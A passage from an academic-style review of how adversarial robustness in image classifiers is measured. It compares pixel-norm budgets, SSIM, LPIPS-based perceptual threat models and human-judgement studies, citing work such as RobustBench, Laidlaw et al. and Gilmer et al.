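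Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three follow-up papers showed to be less robust than first reported. They see these repeated refutations as a warning about relying on a quantity that is so hard to compute. But the follow-up papers could refute the original claims only because those claims were precise.

A fixed bound also makes results from different years comparable. *RobustBench* runs the same four attacks in sequence on every model, passing each attack only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. It excludes some kinds of model, such as those that answer at random, because they tend to make attacks fail without being more robust. In 2026 the package page of *RobustBench* still uses the budgets in the original paper. The best $\ell_\infty$ result on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.56% in the version of the leaderboard that the paper shows to 73.71% on the package page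 (a little below the best model in Bunzel's catalogue). Since the budget is the same, the increase is a real gain on that test.

The bound also makes proofs possible. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, build on a method that certifies an image $x$ with label $y$ by checking that

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_t(x+\delta)\big]>0\quad\text{for every wrong label } t,$$

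where $z_y$ and $z_t$ are the network's scores for the two labels. If the right label wins by a positive margin even at the minimum, no image in the ball changes the answer. Finding the exact minimum is too hard because each unit of the network computes $z=\max(\hat z,0)$, which has a kink at zero. The method replaces the kink with three linear inequalities. If $\hat z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, they are

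$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad (u-l)\,z\le u(\hat z-l).$$

These describe a triangle that contains the kinked line. The $\ell_\infty$ ball is also a list of linear inequalities, an upper and a lower limit for each pixel value, so the problem becomes a linear program that standard software can solve. Because the triangle allows some outputs that the network can't produce, the method may fail to certify a safe image, but it never certifies an unsafe one. Nobody has a comparable list of inequalities for "looks the same to a person". Zhang and Evans give this as their reason for using $\ell_\infty$, but concede that $\ell_p$ distances don't adequately measure perceptual similarity.

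### What a failure inside the ball establishes

If the label holds throughout the ball, anyone looking at a misclassified image there would recognise the mistake. An ordinary network on the package page of *RobustBench* classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0.00% under attack at 8/255.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the $\ell_p$ threat model is very limited and that a model robust under it may not be robust to realistic threats. But they argue that a model that isn't robust under it is "almost certainly" not robust to realistic threats either, since realistic attackers can usually do more than make small changes to pixels. This argument would not apply to an attacker who cannot set individual pixel values, such as someone who can only alter objects in front of a camera. With that exception, $\ell_p$ robustness is necessary but not sufficient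 for robustness to realistic threats, which is also how *RobustBench* describes it.

The choice of one particular $\varepsilon$ still looks arbitrary. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, propose to plot the result for every budget at once. For a norm $n$, their robustness curve is the function

$$\varepsilon\ \mapsto\ \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{some } x' \text{ with } n(x-x')\le\varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq y\big].$$

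A model's worst-case error rate equals its ordinary error rate when $\varepsilon=0$ and never falls as the budget $\varepsilon$ grows. If the curves of two models cross, which one counts as more robust depends on the budget.

The choice of norm can also change the curve's shape. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ curves differ only by stretching along the $\varepsilon$ axis ($\ell_1$ adds up the sizes of all the changes). This does not hold for curved boundaries. In their example, the points lie at an $\ell_2$ distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so the $\ell_2$ curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a single budget, while the other two rise in steps.

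For the same value of $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_\infty$ ball contains the $\ell_2$ ball, but the two standard CIFAR-10 budgets have different values and neither ball contains the other. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so moving all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 1.74,$$

well over the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. That budget in turn lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

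Göpfert and colleagues end with a claim about people. Changes that are small in an $\ell_p$ norm are frequently imperceptible, so they call robustness to them "a reasonable lower bound" for robustness in human perception distance. It is easy to read this the wrong way round. Suppose that people cannot tell any image in the ball from the original. The indistinguishable images then include the whole ball and others besides, and an attacker who may use all of them does at least as well. In terms of robust accuracy,

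$$\text{all indistinguishable images}\ \le\ \text{the norm ball}\ \le\ \text{any one attack in the ball}.$$

The error rate inside the ball is a lower bound on the error rate over all images that look the same as the original, so accuracy inside the ball is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Low accuracy inside the ball therefore proves that the model is also fragile in this wider sense. High accuracy doesn't prove that the model is robust in this sense, even with a certificate, because a certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy only for images inside the ball.

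### A toy problem and its outcome

Goodfellow presented the norm ball as a toy problem, not as a model of real attacks. One of his lecture slides is titled "Norm Balls: A Toy Game", and he compares the game to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He hoped that some simple idea would win the game and also work on inputs that are hard to score automatically.

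By 2018 Goodfellow was calling the outcome disappointing. The best defences came from adversarial training, which directly optimises the score, and they didn't generalise outside the ball. For example, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model resisted every published attack within its $\ell_\infty$ ball for months, but other researchers broke it by switching to an $\ell_1$ ball. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, concluded that the field needed more realistic ways to evaluate classifiers. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that work on small-norm changes can still be useful basic research.

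Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, adds that robust accuracy isn't a worst-case measure even inside the ball, because it averages over randomly drawn starting images, while an attacker may be able to choose one. He still thinks adversarial training and certified defences help models cope with inputs that differ from their training data. The RobustBench website makes a similar but broader claim, citing research in which norm-robust models were useful for transfer learning (reusing a network on a new task) and were easier to interpret.

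These benefits are a reason to keep training such models. They don't make the ball a better description of which images look alike.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) divide the objection into two parts. A small distance is *necessary* for likeness if every image that looks like the original lies within the bound, and *sufficient* if every image within the bound looks like the original. They argue that a small distance under the common norms is neither necessary nor sufficient.

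Two images can look alike without being close in norm. Suppose a 32 by 32 colour image has a black left half and a white right half, and it is shifted one pixel to the right, with the gap at the left edge filled with black. A person barely notices the change, because only one column goes from white to black. But that column has 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 96 values change by 1, and the $\ell_2$ distance is $\sqrt{96}\approx 9.8$. This is more than five times the $\ell_2$ distance from the centre of the 8/255 ball to its farthest point. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is 1, the largest possible.

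Ordinary photographs have softer edges, but slight shifts still produce large distances. A one-pixel shift gives every pixel the value of its neighbour, so the shifted picture stays in the $\ell_\infty$ ball only if no two side-by-side pixels differ by more than 8 brightness levels in any colour. Almost any visible outline exceeds that limit. Sharif and colleagues measured two small photographs, of a dog and a horse, after slight shifts or rotations that fooled a network. Both were at least 15.83 from the originals in $\ell_2$ distance, where the maximum is 55.43.

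Three online studies, one per norm, tested sufficiency with 399 participants in all. Separate groups saw different versions of the same images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images changed to fool only a network, and a third saw images changed by a similar amount to mislead people as well. The networks were Mądry and colleagues' robust models. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing the best of ten labels for each. If the groups disagree about what an image shows, the versions can't look alike. Participants weren't asked how similar two images were because images can be alike in many ways.

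For the $\ell_0$ study, a team member edited MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible until the network's answer changed. For the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ studies, an algorithm altered the images, aiming for a high SSIM score to avoid misleading people and a low score to mislead them. The table gives the share of labels that participants got right.

| Change | Unaltered | Changed to fool the network | Changed to mislead people too |
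|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$: about 4–5% of pixels, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $\ell_2$: 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $\ell_\infty$: 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The $\ell_0$ result is the most striking because changing about 35 pixels was enough to make people read a different digit, with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5. In the other two studies, average confidence was about 3, so many of those images had probably become hard to read without clearly turning into something else.

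An $\ell_2$ change of 6 is twelve times the standard budget, and an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose the $\ell_2$ figure because they found no published limit for what people fail to notice. They accept that lower thresholds might be sufficient, but warn that attacks might then stop working. This is of little concern at 8/255, where attacks make the ordinary network misclassify every image and lower the accuracy of the top model on the package page by 20 percentage points. So the experiments don't show that the standard budgets are too large, but they do rule out enlarging the ball until it includes small shifts. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 9.8 contains every change of size 6, including those that misled people.

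No choice of $\varepsilon$ fixes this, because a norm depends only on the difference between two images. Göpfert and colleagues note that whether a person detects a change also depends on the image being changed. Sharif and colleagues consider using a separate threshold for each image, which would require a way to set the thresholds automatically. They also tried SSIM on a portrait and a copy with another person's face swapped in. The pair scored 0.95 out of 1, higher than the portrait and a noisy copy (0.87).

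### Adding more threat models

Defenders can reply that testers can add shifts as a separate threat model with the same virtues, instead of fitting them into a norm ball. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a shift of up to three pixels in each direction, and a program can try all 49 such shifts. Rotations work in much the same way. *RobustBench* points to research on spatial and colour changes as attempts to get closer to human perception, and Goodfellow himself recommended attack models other than norm balls.

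This repairs the failure of necessity, one family of changes at a time, but it can't repair a failure of sufficiency. Sharif and colleagues point out that if a rule admits images that don't look alike, those images are still admitted when it is combined with a second rule and an image needs to pass only one of them. Requiring an image to pass both rules instead excludes every look-alike that either rule excludes.

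The list of families also has no natural end. Gilmer and colleagues let an attacker change the background of MNIST images in any way, except for a two-pixel margin around the digit. The digit stayed clear to a human reader, but the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model was 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without any knowledge of the model, and typically needed six tries to find an error. Shifts and rotations cover neither attack. A norm ball large enough to include the changed backgrounds would also contain images of other digits.

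Training a model to resist one family of perturbations can make it less robust to another. The package page of *RobustBench* compares four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classifies 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations get between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across the full collection of corruptions that includes fog, so a tester who had left out fog would have seen only the benefit.

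Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, calls the bounded setting "somewhat contrived" and wants models that withstand rotation, scaling, lighting changes, blur, occlusion and shadow together. Those six families allow 63 combinations, even before setting limits on the strength of each change. Borji's definition doesn't need a list, because it counts any change that preserves the true label and makes the model wrong. But applying it requires knowing the true label of every changed image, a requirement that label propagation was meant to remove.

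## The case for learned perceptual metrics

Supporters of perceptual metrics want to replace the norm ball, and the growing list of extra threat models, with a single bound on how different an image looks. The attacker may shift, recolour or warp the picture, or change it in a way nobody has thought of yet, as long as its perceptual distance from the original stays small. Even an imperfect metric would be an improvement if it followed human perception more closely than pixel distance does.

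### SSIM: luminance, contrast and structure

SSIM compares summary statistics of two images. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, write it for grey images as a product of three terms, one each for luminance, contrast and structure:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2m_1m_2+k_1}{m_1^2+m_2^2+k_1}\cdot\frac{2s_1s_2+k_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2+k_2}\cdot\frac{v+k_3}{s_1s_2+k_3}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two images' mean pixel values, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations, and $v$ is the covariance between their pixel values. The small constants $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

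In a photograph with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, brightening every pixel by 0.1 affects only the luminance term and lowers SSIM to 0.98. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has about the same $\ell_2$ size, but it lowers SSIM to 0.89, mostly through the structure term.

Hameed and György illustrate this with two altered copies of an MNIST "3". The copies are almost equally far from the original in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ (the $\ell_2$ distances are 2.69 and 2.67). However, one is nearly unrecognisable, with an SSIM of 0.39, while the other is easy to read, with an SSIM of 0.58.

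They then built an attack designed to keep SSIM high instead of a norm small. It sets one minimum for luminance and another for contrast and structure combined, and penalizes altered images that fall below either. They tested it on an MNIST network adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The usual $\ell_\infty$ attack at that budget fooled the network on 7% of images, while the SSIM attack fooled it on almost all of them. The SSIM attack's success rate was still above 80% when only altered images with an SSIM of at least 0.8 counted.

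The right threshold is less clear. Hameed and György looked through their CIFAR-10 images and judged that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough to keep the class recognisable, but that changes could be visible even at 0.95. An SSIM threshold might therefore roughly describe content-preserving changes, but not imperceptible ones.

SSIM also did no better than $\ell_2$ distance on Zhang and colleagues' forced-choice data. It agreed with people 63.1% of the time, compared with 63.2% for $\ell_2$ distance. Zhang and colleagues point out that SSIM wasn't designed for distortions that move parts of the picture, which their dataset includes.

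### How LPIPS computes a distance

LPIPS compares what a neural network computes from the two images. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pass both images through the same fixed network, such as AlexNet, and keep the outputs of several layers (five for AlexNet). The output of layer $l$ is a grid of $H_l\times W_l$ locations, with a list of numbers at each location. Each number measures how strongly the network responds there to one learned pattern, such as an edge or a texture.
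2. Rescale the list at each location to length 1. Call the results $\hat y^l_{hw}$ for the first image and $\hat y^l_{0hw}$ for the second.
3. Subtract one list from the other and multiply each entry by a weight from $w_l$, which sets how much each pattern counts.
4. Square the results and add them up, average over locations, and sum over layers.

In one formula,

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\big\|_2^2,$$

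where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a location has just two patterns, with responses (3, 4) in one image and (6, 8) in the other. Both lists rescale to (0.6, 0.8), so the difference is zero. Responses of (4, 3) would rescale to (0.8, 0.6) and contribute 0.08 before weighting. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the mix of patterns at each place and ignores their overall strength.

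Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from human judgements. They used about 151,000 training examples, each with two people's judgements of which of two distorted patches was closer to the reference. A small second network predicts the person's choice from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusts the weights to improve that prediction. The main network stays frozen, so with VGG, another well-known image classifier, there are only 1,472 weights to learn.

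These weights add little. Even without them, AlexNet's features agreed with people 68.9% of the time, about halfway between $\ell_2$ distance and the human consistency of 73.9%. Learning the weights improved the three networks tested by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the outputs of real image-processing programs.

Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the whole network to fit the human judgements. This raised its agreement with people on the kinds of distortion in the training data, but lowered it on the outputs of real programs. A metric tuned this way may also be unreliable in robustness research, because attacks produce changes that no set of human judgements was collected to cover.

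### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, turned LPIPS into a threat model. They start from an ideal distance that measures how different two images look to a person, and a threshold below which the two are indistinguishable. Nobody can compute that distance, so they use LPIPS instead. An attack succeeds if it finds an image $\tilde x$ such that

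$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad d(x,\tilde x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a vector of all the rescaled features, with each layer's entries divided by $\sqrt{H_lW_l}$. This version of LPIPS leaves out the learned weights and takes a square root, so it is the Euclidean distance between feature vectors. With AlexNet, it can't exceed $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, because the features are never negative and so each of the five layers adds at most 2 to the squared distance. Laidlaw and colleagues mostly test with a bound of 0.5. They use the same bound for every image, though they accept that the ideal threshold may differ between images.

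Enforcing the bound takes some work. An attack that leaves an $\ell_\infty$ ball can return by trimming each pixel value to its limit, but there is no equally simple rule for an LPIPS ball. Laidlaw and colleagues give two methods. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) treats the features as approximately linear around the current image and calculates which small step of a given LPIPS length raises the loss most. After each step, it pulls the image back if it has left the ball. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) instead maximises

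$$L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $L$ is the margin by which the best wrong label beats the right one. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with distance outside it. The attack starts with a small $\lambda$, multiplies it by ten whenever the result lies outside the ball, and tries again, for five rounds in all. If the image is still outside at the end, a final step pulls it in.

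The defence, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), uses Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula with the LPIPS ball as the set of allowed changes. Because training runs the attack repeatedly, it uses a faster version of LPA that skips the final step, so some training images lie outside the stated bound. One variant measures distance with AlexNet. The other uses the network being trained, so the set of allowed changes shifts as that network learns. Laidlaw and colleagues always test with AlexNet's distance, which keeps the bound the same for every model.

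They chose AlexNet after repeating Zhang and colleagues' same-or-different test with original and altered photographs. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. Across the combinations of attack and strength, the average AlexNet distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different", the highest of any distance they tried.

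But a group average doesn't show whether the bound works for individual images or for every attack. At a bound of 0.5, people called 9% of PPGD's images and 27% of LPA's different, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. So a more thorough search within the bound finds more changes that people notice.

### Robustness to unforeseen changes

Laidlaw and colleagues' best argument requires only that LPIPS approximate human perception. If the LPIPS ball contains most of the changes that people can't see, a model that is robust to the whole ball will also be robust to kinds of change that nobody specified in advance. A norm ball would have to be enormous to contain as many of these changes. When Laidlaw and colleagues measured several kinds of attack, $\ell_p$ distances varied widely between kinds, while LPIPS distances were similar for attacks that were about equally visible.

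They tested the argument on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using five attacks that PAT had not trained on. Two are the usual norm attacks, and the other three alter the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, bend the image, or recolour it. A network with ordinary training labels 89.1% of unaltered images correctly, but no more than 2.4% under any of these attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three models with other kinds of training. "All five" is the share of images that the model labels correctly under all five attacks.

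| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | JPEG | Bending | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_2$ | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT (own features) | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

PAT more than doubles the best result on all five attacks together. Training against $\ell_2$ changes is still slightly better on the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and JPEG attacks, so the gain comes from bending and recolouring, which pixel norms measure badly. This is what one would expect if an LPIPS ball fits the set of images that look alike better than a pixel-norm ball does. PAT also helps with random corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects. On average, these corruptions raise its error 37% as much as they raise AlexNet's, compared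 with 41% for the $\ell_2$-trained model.

The combined test on CIFAR-10 included every attack except JPEG. PAT with AlexNet's features reached 27.8% accuracy, compared with 21.4% for the best model trained directly on the test attacks, which took about four times as long to train. However, PAT's accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the directly trained model. The PAT variant that uses its own features kept 82.4% on unaltered images, but its combined score of 21.9% was only 0.5 points above the directly trained model's.

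These scores also depend heavily on how large the training changes are. Reducing the AlexNet bound from 1 to 0.7 in training lowered the combined score from 27.8% to 16.7%. In the variant that uses its own features, forcing every training image to stay inside the stated bound lowered the score from 21.9% to 5.8%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the second drop to the smaller training changes that result. But larger changes don't fully explain PAT's breadth. A model trained on bending at twice the usual strength beat PAT on that attack, 76.1% to 64.5%, but scored only 0.2% on the combined test.

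The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with the argument. LPA, which stays inside the LPIPS ball, reduces PAT's accuracy to 2.4%. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model keeps 9.8% accuracy. PAT models are therefore fragile inside the ball they trained on, so robustness to the whole ball can't be what protects them from bending and recolouring.

### Certificates from nearest prototypes

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) obtained far more robustness inside the LPIPS ball with a simpler classifier. The classifier learns a set of reference points, called prototypes, for each class and gives an image the label of the nearest one. This is the nearest-reference rule from the proof of Lemma 4, applied with an imperfect distance. The prototypes are points in AlexNet's feature space, so they don't have to correspond to real images.

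The rule comes with a simple guarantee. Let $a$ be the distance from an image to the nearest prototype of the right class, and $b$ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If an attacker moves the image by $r$, the triangle inequality means that the first distance is at most $a+r$ and the second is at least $b-r$. The answer can't change as long as $a+r<b-r$, or

$$r<\frac{b-a}{2}.$$

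With $a=1.0$ and $b=1.8$, for example, no change of LPIPS size below 0.4 can alter the label. Voráček and Hein improve on this bound by excluding many points in feature space that no image could reach, since AlexNet's rescaled feature vectors have a fixed length and no negative entries.

Their CIFAR-10 classifier labels 80.3% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified robust accuracy of 40.5%. They compare this with the PAT model whose accuracy under attack was 9.8%. The true gap can only be wider, because 40.5% is a lower bound on their classifier's robust accuracy and 9.8% is an upper bound on the PAT model's.

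This classifier is robust in LPIPS but does poorly under $\ell_\infty$ attack. Its accuracy was 49% at a budget of 1/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. The much less certain PAT model kept 28.7% accuracy at 8/255. Voráček and Hein conclude that it is an open question whether the LPIPS threat model leads to robustness against other threats.

Their certificates cover every image in the LPIPS ball, so any $\ell_\infty$ change that fools the classifier on a certified image must lie outside that ball. At 4/255, this must hold for at least 38% of the test images. Yet in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, which used larger photographs, people judged only 11% of images with $\ell_\infty$ changes of that size to be different. LPIPS thus assigns large distances to some changes that people would probably miss. This would be expected if the network inside the metric is itself easy to fool, which *Adversarially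 Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports for both LPIPS and newer metrics.

### Does the metric borrow the solution?

LPIPS uses features that AlexNet learned by classifying ImageNet photographs, so it seems to solve part of the task whose robustness it is meant to test. The nearest-prototype results lend this some support. The classifier gets 80.3% of CIFAR-10 images right in LPIPS space, while a similar one that measures $\ell_2$ distance between pixels gets 48.6%.

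Attacks that use LPIPS support the same conclusion. *Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the $\ell_2$ penalty in Carlini and Wagner's attack with LPIPS. The pixel changes became much larger, and some resembled a change of lighting. When a classifier was given only the change, it returned the label of either the original or the altered image 73% to 87% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 36% to 48% for the $\ell_2$ attack. Changes that are small under LPIPS can therefore contain a lot of what a classifier uses to recognise an image.

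Defenders of LPIPS can reply that a network that classifies images only roughly can still give a useful distance between similar images. In a robustness test, the metric compares a photograph with an altered copy. To detect that the copy is blurred or warped, the network needs features that respond to edges and textures, but it doesn't need to identify a dog's breed.

The best evidence for this comes from *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022), which computed unweighted LPIPS distances with 722 ImageNet networks and scored them against the human judgements from Zhang and colleagues. The scores rose with classification accuracy up to a point, then fell. The best scores came from networks that classify only 20% to 40% of ImageNet images correctly.

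EfficientNet-B5, a modern classifier with 66.3% accuracy on small images, scored 67.2. ResNet-18, with 52.0% accuracy, scored 68.5, and a shallow six-layer network scored 69.1. Shallow networks whose training stopped early scored highest, at 70.2, matching the best networks trained directly on the human judgements. An untrained network scored 64.3.

The differences are small, and Kumar and colleagues couldn't find the cause. They tested, for instance, whether the low-scoring networks were less sensitive to distortions, and found no correlation. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a good perceptual metric must be a good classifier. The results also correct a conclusion of Zhang and colleagues, who compared fewer, older networks and expected features that were better at classification to be better at judging similarity too.

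Class labels don't seem to be necessary. Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained on other tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting some colour channels from others. Their features matched people's similarity judgments about as well as classifiers' features did. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) bases its distance on a linear prediction task that needs no labels. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS distances from an untrained network tracked people's answers about adversarial images better than $\ell_2$ distance did.

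This is a good answer to the objection that the metric must already solve the classification task. But a network trained to solve jigsaw puzzles may still share the classifier's faults, and using a weaker classifier doesn't obviously help either.

### Metrics in 2025 and 2026

Newer metrics are designed to capture similarities that LPIPS misses, such as a shared pose or layout. DreamSim (2023) was trained on human judgements of computer-generated images that differ in high-level ways. *CLPIPS* (2026) reports that DreamSim outperforms LPIPS in some settings where meaning matters, and that a 2025 study improved low-level metrics with features from foundation models (large general-purpose networks). But it finds that existing metrics still fail to reproduce the judgements of particular users on particular tasks. To address this, it fine-tunes LPIPS on people's rankings of generated images.

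Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, argue that a single number is the wrong output, because people's answers depend on which aspect they compare. They collected about a million judgements on some 24,000 sets of three generated images. Participants picked the odd one out with respect to a stated aspect, such as colour, lighting or pose, or overall. The researchers then fine-tuned a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) to score how alike two images are in the aspect named in a prompt. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for images $i$ and $j$, the model predicts that the third image, $k$, is the odd one out with probability

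$$p(k)=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{12}/\tau}+e^{s_{13}/\tau}+e^{s_{23}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities differ. Training brings these probabilities closer to the shares of people who chose each image.

Wang and colleagues found that even the strongest general-purpose vision-language models' judgments of similarity in a stated aspect often differed from people's, and that their fine-tuned model came considerably closer. LPIPS can't take the aspect into account, so it gives the same result whether the question is about colour or pose. But the images in each set differ far more than a photograph and its altered copy do, so this limitation doesn't make LPIPS a bad measure of small changes.

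A metric that takes a prompt could in principle measure what a robustness test needs, which is whether two images show the same kind of object regardless of lighting and background. But a vision-language model that can judge this can usually name the object too. The reply that a rough classifier is enough holds for LPIPS because LPIPS measures low-level change, but the reply becomes weaker as metrics get better at judging content.

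## The case for human judgement and concrete threat models

Norm balls, SSIM and LPIPS all limit the attacker with a formula. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the limit should instead come from the attacker's purpose. A defender would ask what a particular attacker needs an image to show, and people would judge whether an altered image still shows it.

### What an attacker has to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attack would fail if a person could see the change, but reported in 2018 that they "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". Attackers often benefit from subtlety, for example because a subtle attack takes longer to notice. But if an invisible change doesn't work, they can usually make a more visible one or start from a different image.

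In the attacks that they did find, the attacker only has to preserve the content. People who watch a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed, so they put up with obvious changes. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person needs viewers to recognise that person. A user who wants to get banned material onto a social network can start from any banned picture. Spammers often compose image spam from scratch, so there is no original for a metric to compare it with.

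Gilmer and colleagues also examined the scenarios that other researchers had used to justify small perturbations, and found easier attacks that require no knowledge of machine learning. In one popular scenario, an attacker subtly changes a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker could knock the sign over instead, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. In another, an attacker alters a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The misreading would only lead to a human review, whereas a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat the human reviewer too.

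The simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences, including Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual training, make this easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered images.

A concrete threat model can also suggest defences outside the classifier. A social network might ban a user after the first prohibited upload, which gives attackers few chances to learn by trial and error. This wouldn't change the classifier's robust accuracy, but it could stop many attacks.

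### Attacks that benefit from being invisible

Ad blocking is the best candidate so far for a setting that requires invisible changes. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) propose it in *AdVersarial*, in direct reply to Gilmer and colleagues. Some ad blockers use a neural network to recognise advertisements by their appearance. An ad network has a particular ad to show, so it can't keep trying different ads until one gets through, and it doesn't want users to notice any tampering. It can also study the whole classifier, because the ad blocker runs on the user's computer. The researchers fooled all seven visual detectors they tested, with a 100% success rate. In one attack, a Facebook user posts an altered image that makes the ad blocker hide another user's post.

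Even here, the ad only has to look normal and carry its message, which is a weaker requirement than being indistinguishable from the original. Users never see the original, so they probably wouldn't notice a faint texture that looks like part of the design.

Much the same applies to tools that alter personal photographs to stop image generators from learning a face, such as the one 26 volunteers tested in the *h-space* study. The owner wants a good portrait, but a slightly grainy one would still protect them.

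Evidence from real attacks mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) points to abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studies images that get past automatic filters and that criminals use to advertise pornography. These images contain visible noise, odd shapes or transparent boxes, but people can still read the advertisement. But invisible attacks would be harder to discover, so their absence from such collections is weak evidence that nobody uses them.

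Borji adds that an attacker needs to hide a change only if somebody is looking at the image. Nobody checks each image in a face-verification system that processes millions of them, because the system was automated to avoid that work.

### Visible changes that leave the content plain

Gilmer and colleagues' background test on MNIST, which reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' leading defence to 0%, represented the harassment case. The altered image had to show the original digit clearly, just as a harasser's picture has to show the victim. Gilmer and colleagues therefore protected every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two steps of a bright one, and let the attacker set the rest freely.

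This rule doesn't use a distance between images, but it only suits bright digits on a dark background. For photographs, Gilmer and colleagues imagine an attacker marking the background by hand.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested both models and people on visibly altered photographs. They covered the images with a semi-transparent grid of coloured hexagons, seven per row and column, each with another hexagon inside it. Six people labelled 25 images at each of four opacities, choosing from ten very different classes with no time limit. The models chose from the same classes but labelled the whole dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with opacity on a scale from 0 to 255.

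| | No mask | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 99.9 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
| CLIP-ViT-B-16 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 69.1 |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 86.5 |
| ResNet50, trained on similar masks | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 87.2 |

The 67-point gap between people and the ordinary ResNet50 at the highest opacity is far too large to be due to chance. People still recognised nearly all of the images, so the mask preserves the class and the network's errors are genuine misclassifications.

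The comparison with the best models is less clear. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people are more robust at every opacity, but the ResNet50 trained on masks did slightly better than people at opacities 64 and 96. At 128, people led by about six points. Their score at that opacity comes from 150 answers, ten of them wrong, on only 25 images.

On the full ImageNet task, the same mask at opacity 128 made 31 of the 36 models misclassify more than half of the images they had previously got right. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, and nobody tested whether people could still tell them apart behind the mask.

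Measuring accuracy at several strengths also avoids choosing a single budget. Borji had proposed comparing people and models this way, by plotting how each one's accuracy falls as the change grows.

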